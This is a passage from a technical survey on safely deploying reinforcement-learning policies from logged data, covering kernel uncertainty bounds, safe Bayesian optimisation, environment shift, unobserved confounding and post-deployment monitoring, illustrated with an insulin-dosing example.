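Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replace γ with a quantity computed from the observed inputs. In their tests with 50 measurements, the whole multiplier was between 4.2 and 5.0 for δ from 0.1 down to 0.0001. They generated 50 functions and 10,000 datasets for each, and no function left its bounds when the kernel was correct.

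They also tested wrong length-scales. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the analyst used 0.2, the bounds again never failed. In the opposite case, with a true length-scale of 0.2 and an assumed one of 0.5, some functions left their bounds more often than δ allows:

| δ | Functions out of 50 with too many failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 13 |

The researchers found these failures only when they built the test functions from a special set of basis functions, not when they used ordinary sums of bumps. A simulation can therefore fail to reveal this problem if its test functions are too similar.

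The paper states that the guarantee holds unchanged whenever the assumed length-scale is too short. This is nearly right, but the argument assumes that a function's norm does not rise when measured with the shorter length-scale, and it can. For example, a bump with ℓ = 1 and a norm of 1 has a norm of about 1.7 when measured with ℓ = 0.25. To be safe, the analyst should multiply B by the ratio of the longest plausible length-scale to the assumed one, raised to the power d/2. That factor is at most 2 in this example, but it would be about 1,000 with ten inputs.

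Fiedler and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for a wrong kernel if the analyst knows how far it can be from the right one. This bound contained every function in the failing test, but its average width was about 95. A function with a norm of 2, like the one they plot, stays between −2 and 2, so a gate could not use a bound that wide.

### Trying only points that clear a threshold

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies a kernel bound to every trial instead of to one final deployment. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works. The user supplies a safety threshold h, some inputs already known to be safe, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is a limit on how steeply f can change. The algorithm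 then repeats four steps:

1. Compute lower and upper bounds on f from the data so far.
2. Add to the safe set every input x for which some safe input x′ has a lower bound of at least h + L|x − x′|.
3. Within the safe set, find the inputs that could be the best, and those that could enlarge the set if they turned out well.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

If the safety threshold h is 0.3, the Lipschitz constant L is 2, and a known safe setting has a lower bound of 0.5, every setting within 0.1 of it also counts as safe. Each choice depends on earlier results, so the proof needs the wider, sequential bound, which must hold at all inputs and times at once.

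That bound is often so wide that the algorithm cannot explore. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had replaced the multiplier with a guess, such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function to see what this does:

| Multiplier | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with δ = 0.01 and the true norm | 0 |
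| Computed with δ = 0.01 and B set to 2.5, below the true norm | 1,338 |

The guarantee allows 100 unsafe runs at δ = 0.01. The formula stayed within that limit when B was correct, but unsafe runs reached 13 times the limit when B was too small. This is only one function, but it is enough to show that a computed multiplier gives no protection if B is itself a guess.

B is hard to choose because finite data give only a lower bound on the norm. When ℓ = 1, a function with exact values of 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.5 must have a norm of at least 2.13, but the norm could be much larger if the function is rougher between those points. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that can be used to derive a numerical upper bound from realistic prior knowledge. A very large B isn't a good solution either, because the algorithm then gets stuck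 at its starting points, and it is unclear what would count as large.

They propose an algorithm called LoSBO that bases safety on the Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x′, it treats x as safe if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

If L and E are correct, no unsafe trial can occur, whatever kernel or multiplier the algorithm uses to choose the next setting to try. The kernel then affects only how quickly the algorithm finds good settings. However, SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best safely reachable setting no longer applies.

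A Lipschitz constant is easier to judge than a norm because it has a physical meaning. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Bounding the Lipschitz constant is also a weaker assumption than bounding the norm. With a squared-exponential kernel, a norm of at most B implies a slope of at most B/ℓ, but a bounded slope does not imply a bounded norm.

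The decision can still depend on the value assumed for L. In the earlier example, with E = 0.3, the setting x = 0.5 passes the gate only if L is at most 0.8. Someone who knows how insulin works may be able to defend that figure, but nobody could defend a figure for an RKHS norm in the same way. Estimating L from trials is risky here because the trials would themselves have to be safe.

### Kernels in problems with many decisions

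Pessimistic value iteration extends to kernels. Kernel regression estimates the Bellman backup at each step, and the penalty Γ is a multiple of σ(s,a). If the kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors and λ = 1, σ equals the square-root term in the linear-model penalty.

The penalty is valid only if B bounds the norm of the Bellman backup of every value function the algorithm might compute. This is a quantitative form of Bellman completeness. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expected reward has norm at most B_r, and that the probability density of reaching any given next state, as a function of the current state and action, has norm at most B_p. If the states fill a unit cube and values lie between 0 and H, every backup then has norm at most B_r + H·B_p, which could serve as B. But B_p, like B, cannot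 be determined from the log.

As with linear models, earlier proofs needed a wider bound to cover every value function the algorithm could produce from the log. Hu and Simchi-Levi avoid much of this widening for *Sobolev* kernels, a family that includes the Matérn kernels, and prove matching upper and lower bounds on regret.

Their result applies to online learning, in which the agent chooses its own actions and learns from the outcomes. With two state dimensions, one action dimension and kernel smoothness ν = 2.5, total regret grows as about T^0.65 over T episodes. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes about seven times as many episodes.

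*Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) also studies online learning, but uses "kernel" in a third sense. Its *smoothing kernel* averages past records, giving nearby ones more weight, and involves no RKHS. The paper assumes only that rewards and transitions change gradually with the state and action. In a problem with the same dimensions, its guarantee requires 64 times as many episodes to halve the average loss, which gives an idea of how much the stronger smoothness assumption helps.

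Neither result provides a test for deciding from a fixed log whether to deploy an agent. Both papers bound the loss of a learner that can collect the data it lacks, and the algorithm of Long and colleagues adds a bonus for uncertainty where a pessimistic one would subtract a penalty. Their concentration inequality for dependent data could be useful offline, but someone would still have to derive the lower bound from it.

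### Searching for the worst trajectory

An analyst can also apply the kernel to the environment's behaviour instead of to the value function. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023) do this with HAMBO, a method presented in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. A Gaussian process fitted to the log estimates this function and gives a range μ ± βσ for each coordinate of the next state, where β is the multiplier from the kernel bound.

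HAMBO then simulates the target policy against an imaginary adversary. At every step, the adversary can shift the predicted next state anywhere within its range to make the policy's total reward as low as possible. The lowest value it can achieve is the lower bound. If the true function lies within the ranges everywhere, the adversary can reproduce the real environment, so the bound cannot exceed the policy's true value.

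The proof does not require the behaviour policy's action probabilities or good coverage. Where the log has few records, the ranges are wide and the adversary has more freedom, so the bound is lower but still valid. A second theorem limits how far the bound can fall below the true value to the average σ along the policy's path times a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Even if each extra step doubled that factor, going from one decision to 20 would multiply it by about 500,000. For smooth kernels such as the squared-exponential, the bound still converges to the true value as the log grows, provided the log covers everything the target policy does.

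In one experiment, HAMBO correctly classified a policy as unsafe, while a simulation that used only the model's average prediction classified it as safe. A point had to travel from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) without entering a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Each policy went in a straight line to (0, y) and then straight to the goal, so any y below about 1.155 would take it through the circle. The log came from a policy with y = 1.6 plus some random variation, and the candidate had y = 1.1. The average prediction kept the candidate outside the circle, but the adversary found a path within the ranges that entered it.

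The researchers tested the bound with Gaussian processes on two simple 100-step control tasks. In one of them, the bound was far too low with fewer than about 150 records, because the adversary could push the simulation into regions the log didn't cover. As the logs grew towards 600 records, the bound approached the true value in both tasks.

For larger problems, HAMBO replaces the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. The experiments covered a pendulum and two simulated walking robots, with logs of 10,000 to 4 million records. Every version of HAMBO stayed below the true value in all five repetitions of each test, while the corresponding methods without an adversary often overestimated it. The bounds became looser as the horizon grew, but more slowly than the theorem allows. At 400 steps, two versions gave pendulum bounds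 too low to fit on the paper's chart.

These results are encouraging but do not establish an error rate, because five repetitions without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. There is also no proof that the ranges from the neural-network versions contain the true function.

Another weak point is that the search for the adversary may not find the worst case in the neural-network version that shifts the predicted state, where a second learning algorithm trains the adversary. The reported value is then higher than the true minimum and could exceed the policy's real value. This can make a gate approve a bad policy, whereas a poor search for a candidate policy only makes it reject more often.

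## What happens to the guarantee when the environment changes

HAMBO's adversary can change the environment only within ranges fitted to the log, and those ranges narrow as the log grows. Like the other bounds so far, HAMBO's bound applies to the environment that produced the log. A clinic deploys its calculator later, when patients may have new diets, new sensors or a different insulin, so the bound may not hold.

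### Policy mismatch and environment shift

*Policy mismatch* is the difference between the log and deployment that arises only because the deployed agent acts differently in the same environment. Importance weights correct for it, and coverage coefficients measure how much data the correction needs. *Environment shift* is a change in the environment, so that the same action in the same state leads to different rewards or next states.

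Importance weights cannot correct for a change in the environment, because they leave out its transition probabilities. If those probabilities change from P to P′, the correct weight has an extra factor of P′(s′|s,a)/P(s′|s,a) at every step. The analyst cannot compute this factor, because the log contains no data from P′. The log would be the same whether nothing changed afterward or the insulin lost half its effect.

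In their policy-improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues explicitly assume that starting states, rewards and transitions are all *stationary*, meaning that their probabilities stay the same over time. They warn that the guarantees are only approximate if this assumption fails, and add that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day to limit the problem. This works for a large website with plenty of new data each day, but a clinic gets only one record per patient per day.

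### How small a change can erase the margin

The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the distribution of trajectories moves by a distance D, a policy's value can fall by at most D. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

V_new(π) ≥ L(π) − D

If the certified lower bound is 0.82 and the required value is 0.80, a shift of D = 0.02 can erase the margin. This would happen, for example, if 2% of all days went from scoring 1 to scoring 0.

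A much smaller change at each step can add up to this. If the next-state probabilities in the old and new environments differ by at most 0.001 at each step, a run in one can be matched to a run in the other so that they agree at each step with probability at least 0.999. Over 20 steps, they agree with probability at least 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980. The trajectory distributions can therefore differ by up to 0.0198, which is almost the entire margin.

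Changes this small are hard to detect. If a dose used to bring blood sugar back to normal with probability 0.500 and now does so with probability 0.499, an analyst who knew the old probability exactly would need about 1.5 million new records of that dose in that state to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level.

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) proves a similar limit for problems with a discount factor γ. If no next-state distribution changes by more than ε in total variation, no policy's return changes by more than 2γR_max ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.001 and rewards scaled so that returns have a range of 1, the limit is 0.019, close to the figure for 20 steps.

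The simplest fix is to subtract D from the lower bound before comparing it with the baseline. This requires no extra data, but the user has to supply D. It is also cautious, since most changes of a given size lower the value by less than D and some raise it.

### Why a larger log does not help

A larger log shrinks the penalty for sampling error but not the effect of a shift. Suppose a policy was worth 0.84 when the clinic collected its data and is worth 0.78 after deployment, with a required value of 0.80. If each return is 0 or 1 and the log consists of direct trials, the Hoeffding gate at δ = 0.05 behaves as follows:

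| Trials | Average lower bound | Chance of deploying the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | Over 99.9% |

With 200 trials, the bound happens to be wide enough to prevent the mistake. With 10,000, the policy passes the gate almost every time, even though the bound is correct for the old environment.

*Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) derives an error bound for policy evaluation with the same structure. One of its terms shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and another is the size of the shift, which does not depend on n. Both terms also grow with the square of the effective horizon.

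Steier recommends using an interval for a policy's value to decide whether to deploy it, and treats a narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value as a sign that deployment is safe. That inference is sound only if the environment is stable, because a large enough log gives a narrow interval even if the environment is about to change.

### Planning for the worst environment in a set

*Distributionally robust* learning replaces the single environment with a set of environments close to the one that generated the logged data, and scores each policy by its lowest value in the set. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) combines this with pessimism about sampling error. In its set, the next-state distribution for each state, action and step can differ from the original by a KL divergence of at most ρ, a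 radius the user chooses.

The algorithm works backwards like pessimistic value iteration, with two changes. It replaces the average value of the next state with the lowest average that any distribution within the radius could give. This looks like a search over every possible distribution, but it reduces to a search over one number λ:

lowest average = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E[exp(−V̂/λ)] − λρ }

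It then subtracts a penalty for sampling error,

b = c (H/ρ) √( log(KHS/δ) / (P̂_min N) )

capped at H. Here K is the number of trajectories, S the number of states, N the number of records of the state-action pair, and P̂_min the smallest nonzero probability that the log gives to any next state. The constant c is unspecified.

The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. Chen and colleagues give the corresponding formulas for two other distances. Under total variation, the worst case moves a probability of ρ from the best next states to the worst one. Under the χ² divergence, it subtracts about √(ρ × variance) from the average. Suppose a good next state, worth 1, has probability 0.9, and a bad one, worth 0, has probability 0.1. The distances then compare as follows:

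| Distance | Lowest average with ρ = 0.01 | Data needed with ρ = 0.2, relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.89 | About a quarter |
| χ² | 0.87 | 5 to 10 times |
| KL | 0.855 | 5 to 55 times |

The last column omits constants and logarithms and assumes γ = 0.95 and a simulator that can sample any state and action. Its KL figures come from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) and assume that the rarest transition has probability 0.01.

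KL and χ² sets also exclude any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the original distribution. If the log contains no sensor failures, no environment in the set estimated from it has one, however large the radius. A total-variation set includes environments with such failures, provided that the analyst has listed sensor failure among the possible states.

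Shi and Chi's method needs a number of logged records proportional to S·C·H⁵/(P_min ρ²ε²), where ε is the acceptable loss and P_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability under the best robust policy. The coverage coefficient C is usually larger than in an ordinary problem, because the log must cover the states that the best robust policy would reach in every environment in the set. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) extends the approach to linear models with total-variation sets, also without requiring data on every state and action.

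When the penalty is valid, the same backward argument shows that the computed value is a lower bound for every environment in the set. But the data requirement is discouraging for a gate. With H = 3, ten states, 10,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and P̂_min = 0.1, reducing the penalty for one state-action pair to 0.1 would take about 1.4 billion records of that pair, even if c were 1. That radius also allows large changes over a long horizon, since each step can move by up to 0.07 in total variation, which over 20 steps could alter as many as 77% of trajectories. Guaranteeing a total change below 0.02 would require a radius of about 0.000002, and the penalty grows as 1/ρ.

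This growth partly reflects the method of proof, since a radius of zero gives the ordinary problem. Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that, with a simulator, a small enough radius requires no more data than ordinary learning. They also show that once the radius ρ reaches log(1/p), where p is the probability of the rarest transition, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst next state that can occur. With p = 0.01, this happens at ρ = 4.6.

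For now, these methods are more useful for finding policies that tolerate change than for certifying them. A gate can instead use the simpler deduction D, which requires a similar judgement from the user but no extra data.

### Forecasting from a drifting record

If the environment changes gradually, a trend may be visible in the log. One option is to use only recent data. If the user assumes that a policy's value changes by at most 0.0001 a day, an average over the last n days can be out of date by about 0.00005n, while the Hoeffding penalty is 1.22/√n. The sum of the two reaches its minimum, about 0.08, at about 530 days. Including older records makes the bound worse, so the margin stays at about 0.08 even with an unlimited history.

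Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast the value instead. Their method, SPIN, tests a candidate policy on held-out data in four steps:

1. For each past episode, use importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have earned, and do the same for the current safe policy.
2. Fit a curve through each series of estimates, using a fixed set of functions of time such as sine waves.
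3. Extend both curves to the future episode of interest. To get confidence intervals, flip the signs of the fitting errors at random many times and refit the curves.
4. Deploy the candidate if its lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound, with an error level of α/2 for each.

The method assumes that the true trend in performance is a combination of functions of time that the user supplies. It also assumes that performance has no sudden jumps, that the policy's own actions don't cause the drift, and that the noise is independent from one episode to the next. Even if these assumptions hold, the intervals reach the stated confidence only as the number of episodes grows without limit.

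Chandak and colleagues considered the alternative assumption that transitions and rewards change slowly, but the resulting limit on how much performance can change is too weak. If next-state distributions moved by 0.001 every day in the earlier discounted example, the limit would allow performance to fall by 0.19 in ten days. The limit is exact in one of their examples, so a better proof could not tighten it in general.

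Forecasting needs more data than averaging. If the noise is constant, the variance of a straight line fitted to equally spaced estimates is, at the end of the record, about four times the variance of their average. Forecasting as far ahead as the record is long raises this to about 28 times.

In a simulated recommender system with seasonal changes in users' interests, Chandak and colleagues counted how often each method deployed a policy worse than the safe one. The target was at most 5%, and the figures are averages over 1,000 settings of each algorithm:

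| Method | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasting with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes stationarity did worst under slow drift. Faster drift made its estimates noisier, so it approved fewer changes. Even if the environment seems to change slowly, an analyst therefore cannot dismiss the problem. SPIN slightly exceeded its target failure rate at the higher speeds, and without drift it improved on the safe policy by less than the stationary method did (0.62 against 0.85). In a diabetes simulator where insulin sensitivity drifted in ways that could violate the assumed trend, SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%.

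*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) argues that extrapolating a trend from the date alone introduces large bias, and relies instead on recurring patterns. For example, its estimator predicts a policy's value on a future Saturday by reweighting data from past Saturdays and using a regression model to adjust for other changes over time. The user picks the recurring feature, such as the weekday, month or season. A finer feature reduces bias but leaves fewer records to reweight. Matching on the weekday, for instance, leaves about a seventh of the log.

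The estimator handles single decisions and is designed to keep the average error small rather than to provide a lower bound, so a gate would need a further step. It also cannot account for a change with no precedent in the log, such as a new type of insulin, unless the regression model happens to predict its effect.

### Causes that the log does not record

Conclusions drawn from a log can be wrong even if the environment never changes, because an unrecorded factor, called an *unobserved confounder*, may affect both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of all patients do well on any dose and half do badly on any dose. Doctors can partly tell the two groups apart but do not record their impression. They give the larger dose with probability 0.55 to the first group and 0.45 to the second.

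A policy of always giving the larger dose has a true value of 0.5. Importance weighting estimates it at 0.55 with one decision, 0.65 with three and 0.98 with 20, and a larger log does not remove the error. The estimates are too high because trajectories with the larger dose throughout come mostly from patients who would have done well anyway. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this form to show that the bias can grow rapidly with the number of decisions.

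*Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues limit this influence with a number Λ (Γ in their notation). For two patients with the same recorded history, the odds of choosing one action over another may differ by a factor of at most Λ. In the dosing example, Λ is about 1.5. If the behaviour policy used only recorded information, as an automatic calculator might, Λ is 1 and there is no confounding.

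If confounding can affect every decision, almost nothing can be guaranteed, so their method assumes that it affects only one known decision. In sepsis care, for example, a patient's unrecorded illnesses may influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, but the staff then follow standard protocols.

Take a single dose that half of patients received, with a good outcome for 70% of them, and a baseline of 0.55. A naive bound divides the estimate by Λ, so it falls below the baseline once Λ exceeds 0.70/0.55 ≈ 1.27. The tighter bound uses the fact that the data already show the outcomes of those who received the dose. Only the other half are in doubt, and in the worst case their odds of a good outcome are lower by a factor of Λ:

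bound = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30Λ)

This stays above 0.55 until Λ reaches 3.5. The value of Λ at which a conclusion fails is its *design sensitivity*. In a sepsis simulator with a true Λ of 5, Namkoong and colleagues compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. The design sensitivity was 5.6 with their bound and 1.75 with the naive bound. These bounds converge to the right limits as the amount of data grows, but a gate would also need to subtract a penalty for sampling error.

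Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step of an endless problem. In return, they assume that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. It could be a fixed trait of the patient or a fresh random draw each time. Their Λ limits how far the odds of an action can differ from the odds estimated from the log. If π_b is the estimated probability, the true inverse probability lies between

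1 + (1/π_b − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ(1/π_b − 1)

(The paper prints these two limits in reverse order.) For an action with an estimated probability of 0.25 and Λ = 2, the inverse probability could be anything from 2.5 to 7 instead of exactly 4. The method finds the lowest long-run value consistent with the data and these limits. Every value in the resulting range is possible under the assumptions, so more data of the same kind cannot narrow the range beyond a certain point. Finding the minimum is difficult, and an approximate search may miss it and give a lower bound that is too high.

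The same value of Λ means different things under the two definitions. Under Kallus and Zhou's definition, a limit of 2 allows the odds for two patients to differ by a factor of up to 4, because one patient's odds can be twice the estimate and the other's half of it.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives exact worst-case formulas for choosing a policy under this kind of limit, but describes the choice of Λ as unresolved. It illustrates two ways to calibrate Λ, both of which may still require expert judgement. One uses the influence of recorded variables as a guide to the influence of hidden ones. The other uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the action. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies single decisions in which hidden confounders affect the logged data and the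 policy will also run in a different setting.

### Monitoring and rollback after deployment

Once a policy is running, its own results show how it performs in the current environment. A clinic can compute an *upper* confidence bound from these results and return to the old calculator if the bound falls below the required value. The delay depends on the size of the drop. With a required value of 0.80 and Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05, a single test needs roughly these numbers of records after the change for an even chance of raising the alarm:

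| Value after the change | Records needed | Good days lost, relative to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 15 |
| 0.78 | 3,700 | 75 |

Smaller drops do more total harm before they are detected because the number of records needed to detect them grows with the inverse square of the shortfall. Collecting 3,700 daily records from one patient would take ten years. A clinic that pooled 1,000 patients would have them in four days, if the change affected all the patients alike. A test that used the variance would need about a third as many records in the last case. Checking every day would require a wider bound, such as a confidence sequence, which would lengthen the delay.

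Past success can also hide a decline. If a policy is worth 0.90 for 1,000 days and then drops to 0.70, its average since deployment takes another 1,000 days to fall to 0.80. Monitoring only a recent window avoids this, but the average over a short window is noisy and can miss small drops.

Rollback helps only if the old policy still works. Chandak and colleagues point out that the safe policy's future performance is as uncertain as the candidate's, which is why SPIN forecasts both. SPIN keeps gathering data and testing new candidates, and retains the safe policy whenever a candidate fails its test. A clinic could also keep a small random share of patients on the old calculator. If outcomes worsen equally in both groups, the cause is probably the environment, and switching back will not help.

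After an alarm, the clinic must decide how much of the old log to keep using. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) analyses how the size of the shift and the log's coverage together determine whether old data still help a learner in the new environment. Its analysis and simulations support using the old data for efficient estimation rather than applying pessimism to them. This advice applies to a learner that keeps collecting data, not to a one-time deployment decision.

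Monitoring limits how long a bad policy runs, but the harm done before the alarm may be permanent. Monitoring is also of little use when outcomes take years to appear, so the clinic then has to allow for changes in the environment before deployment, by requiring the policy's lower confidence bound to exceed the deployment threshold by a larger margin.

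## Simulations in which the true value is known

In a simulator, a researcher can run a policy thousands of times and learn its true value almost exactly. They can then generate a log, compute a lower bound from it and check whether the bound exceeds the true value. Repeating this with many fresh logs measures a gate's error rate directly, which is impossible with a single real log. Because the simulated environment stays the same, these experiments test the statistics but do not cover the risk that the real environment will change.

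If a gate makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The insulin simulations described earlier had no harmful switches in 200 trials, so their true rate of harmful switches could be as high as about 1.5%.

### Error rates on skewed data

In their policy-improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues compared three kinds of 95% lower bound on numbers drawn from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. At each sample size between 20 and 2,000, they ran 100,000 trials and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean:

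| Method | Share of bounds above the true mean |
|---|---|
| Exact bound with a cut-off (Theorem 1) | None at any sample size |
| Student's t-test | Below 5% in small samples, rising towards 5% |
| Bootstrap | Close to 5% at every sample size |

The t-test is conservative in small samples because the distribution is skewed. A sample that includes very large values has a high average but also a large standard deviation, which puts the bound further below the average. The exact bound remains conservative even in large samples. With 2,000 draws from this distribution, it lies about 3.9 standard errors below the average, compared with 1.64 for the t-test.

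Thomas and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because its tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but the gamma's tail is much lighter than the one in their mountain-car data. The largest of 100,000 gamma draws is typically about seven times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the mountain-car log was about 1,650 times the average. The bootstrap's accuracy here is therefore weak evidence that it would be accurate on logs with rare, very large weights.

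### Gates that test their own candidates

The same paper also tested the complete procedure, in which an algorithm searches for a candidate policy, tests it, and collects more data with the best policy approved so far. The tasks were a 4×4 grid, mountain car and an advertising simulator. The baseline was an estimate of the initial policy's value, and δ was 0.05. To find the true values, the researchers ran the policies between 10,000 and 100,000 times.

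No false deployments occurred on the grid or in the advertising simulator. In mountain car, the rate was below 0.6% for every combination of bound and search method. This must be a rate per safety test, since one failure in 100 runs would be 1%. The advertising result comes from only ten runs, so it is compatible with a failure in up to 26% of runs.

These low rates are weak evidence that the 5% limit holds. A false deployment requires a candidate worse than the baseline, and the initial policies left so much room for improvement that the search probably produced few such candidates. In mountain car, all three bounds led to an optimal policy once the log had 5,000 trajectories. A harder test would run many policies slightly worse than the baseline through the gate and count how many pass.

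The results are more informative about reusing test data. The researchers ran the version of their algorithm that keeps all earlier test trajectories. Its formal guarantee holds only until the first change of policy, but reusing the data caused no visible rise in errors. This version also learned faster than a single search and test. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and an approximate bound, it reached an average return of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the single search and test.

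### An advertising policy that really was better

The advertising policy mentioned earlier, which needed 2 million trajectories to pass, comes from a similar simulator in the off-policy evaluation paper by Thomas and colleagues. At each of 20 steps, the policy chose between two groups of advertisements using 31 features of the user, and a click earned a reward of 1. Under the behaviour policy, users clicked on about 0.38% of the advertisements, so most trajectories earned nothing.

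Over a million simulated trajectories each, the target policy earned 12% more clicks than the behaviour policy (0.086 per trajectory against 0.0765). The lower bound approached the target policy's value slowly:

| Trajectories | 95% lower bound | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million from the behaviour policy | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| 5 million from the behaviour policy | 0.0803 | 5% |
| The same 5 million, plus 1 million from the target policy | About 0.081 | 6% |

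The paper prints the last bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint. The researchers collected the extra three million trajectories because a guaranteed improvement of 0.7% might not justify the cost of switching. With three such bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 15%.

Two million trajectories may not always be enough for the bound to exceed the behaviour policy's value. The bound exceeded it by only 0.0005, while the bound's standard deviation across ten repetitions was as high as 0.002 at some log sizes.

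Testing the target policy directly would have taken far less data. If clicks are roughly independent, a t-test on about 2,600 of its trajectories would have an even chance of showing that it beats 0.0765. A company unwilling to show users an untested policy has to collect several hundred times as much data. Most of the difference probably comes from the importance weights, and some of it from the exact bound being conservative.

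Because the target policy really was better, this simulation could not produce a false deployment. It measures how soon a gate approves a good policy but can't show how often a gate would approve a bad one.

### Bootstrap gates with an unknown behaviour policy

The 2015 experiments used known action probabilities and a search that took the later safety test into account. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) studied a more common situation, in which a standard learning algorithm produces the policy and the analyst must estimate the behaviour policy from the log. The tasks were mountain car and a pendulum that the agent must swing upright. A partly trained agent that acted at random 30% of the time generated the data.

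They ran ten rounds of learning and testing. In each round, the learner received 20 new mountain-car trajectories or 100 new pendulum trajectories, and the safety test used a fresh set of 280 or 400. They computed bootstrap lower bounds with three estimators:

- Self-normalised importance weighting, as described earlier.
- A model-based estimator, which learns how the environment behaves and simulates the target policy in the learned model.
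- A doubly robust estimator, which uses a learned model to reduce the noise in importance weighting.

Running each policy for 1,000 episodes gave its true value. The mean errors of the lower bounds, in units of return, were as follows:

| Task and learning method | Self-normalised | Model-based | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, copying the logged actions | 28.7 | 22.7 | 17.6 |
| Mountain car, ordinary value learning | 49.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
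| Pendulum, copying the logged actions | 268.5 | 33.5 | 161.1 |
| Pendulum, learning restricted to actions like those in the log | 602.5 | 25.0 | 307.1 |

The bound from self-normalised weights never detected that a learned policy had become better than the behaviour policy, and its errors grew as the learned policy moved away from the behaviour policy. The other two estimators did detect improvements, and with ordinary value learning in mountain car, both did so by the fourth round.

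Mountain car was an easy test for the model-based estimator because the researchers supplied the rules for rewards and for when an episode ends, so the model only had to predict the next position and speed. The bootstrap accounts for variation between samples but not for a model that cannot represent the environment. With such a model, it could give a narrow range around the wrong value, and more data would not correct the error.

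Abdelwahed and colleagues also counted how often the mountain-car bounds exceeded the true value. The rates were close to the permitted 5%, and two of them were slightly above it. But each rate comes from only 40 runs, so 5% is just two failures. A method with a true error rate of 10% would produce two or fewer failures about 22% of the time, so the experiment can hardly distinguish a correct bound from one that fails twice as often as allowed.

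The count also applies to each round separately, but the procedure stops at the first round in which a policy passes, so the chance of a false deployment over ten rounds could be much higher than 5%. Still, the lower bounds are clearly safer than estimates without a margin, some of which exceeded the true value even for policies that copied the log.

### Changing only well-recorded decisions

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, reduce the risk by limiting what the new policy may change. Their method, Decision Points RL, considers an action in a given state only if the log has at least N records of that action there and its average return is at least as high as that of current practice. If no action qualifies, the method defers to the current decision-maker. It therefore doesn't require the behaviour policy's probabilities, unlike the similar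 method of Laroche and colleagues, which has to reproduce them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy satisfies

V(π) − V(π_b) ≥ −(V_max/(1 − γ)) √( log(C/δ)/N )

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N records. Pairs with fewer records do not affect the bound. In the earlier example with 10 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 3, limiting the possible loss to 0.3 takes about 5,400 records of each pair that the policy may change. The corresponding term in Laroche and colleagues' theorem required about 390,000.

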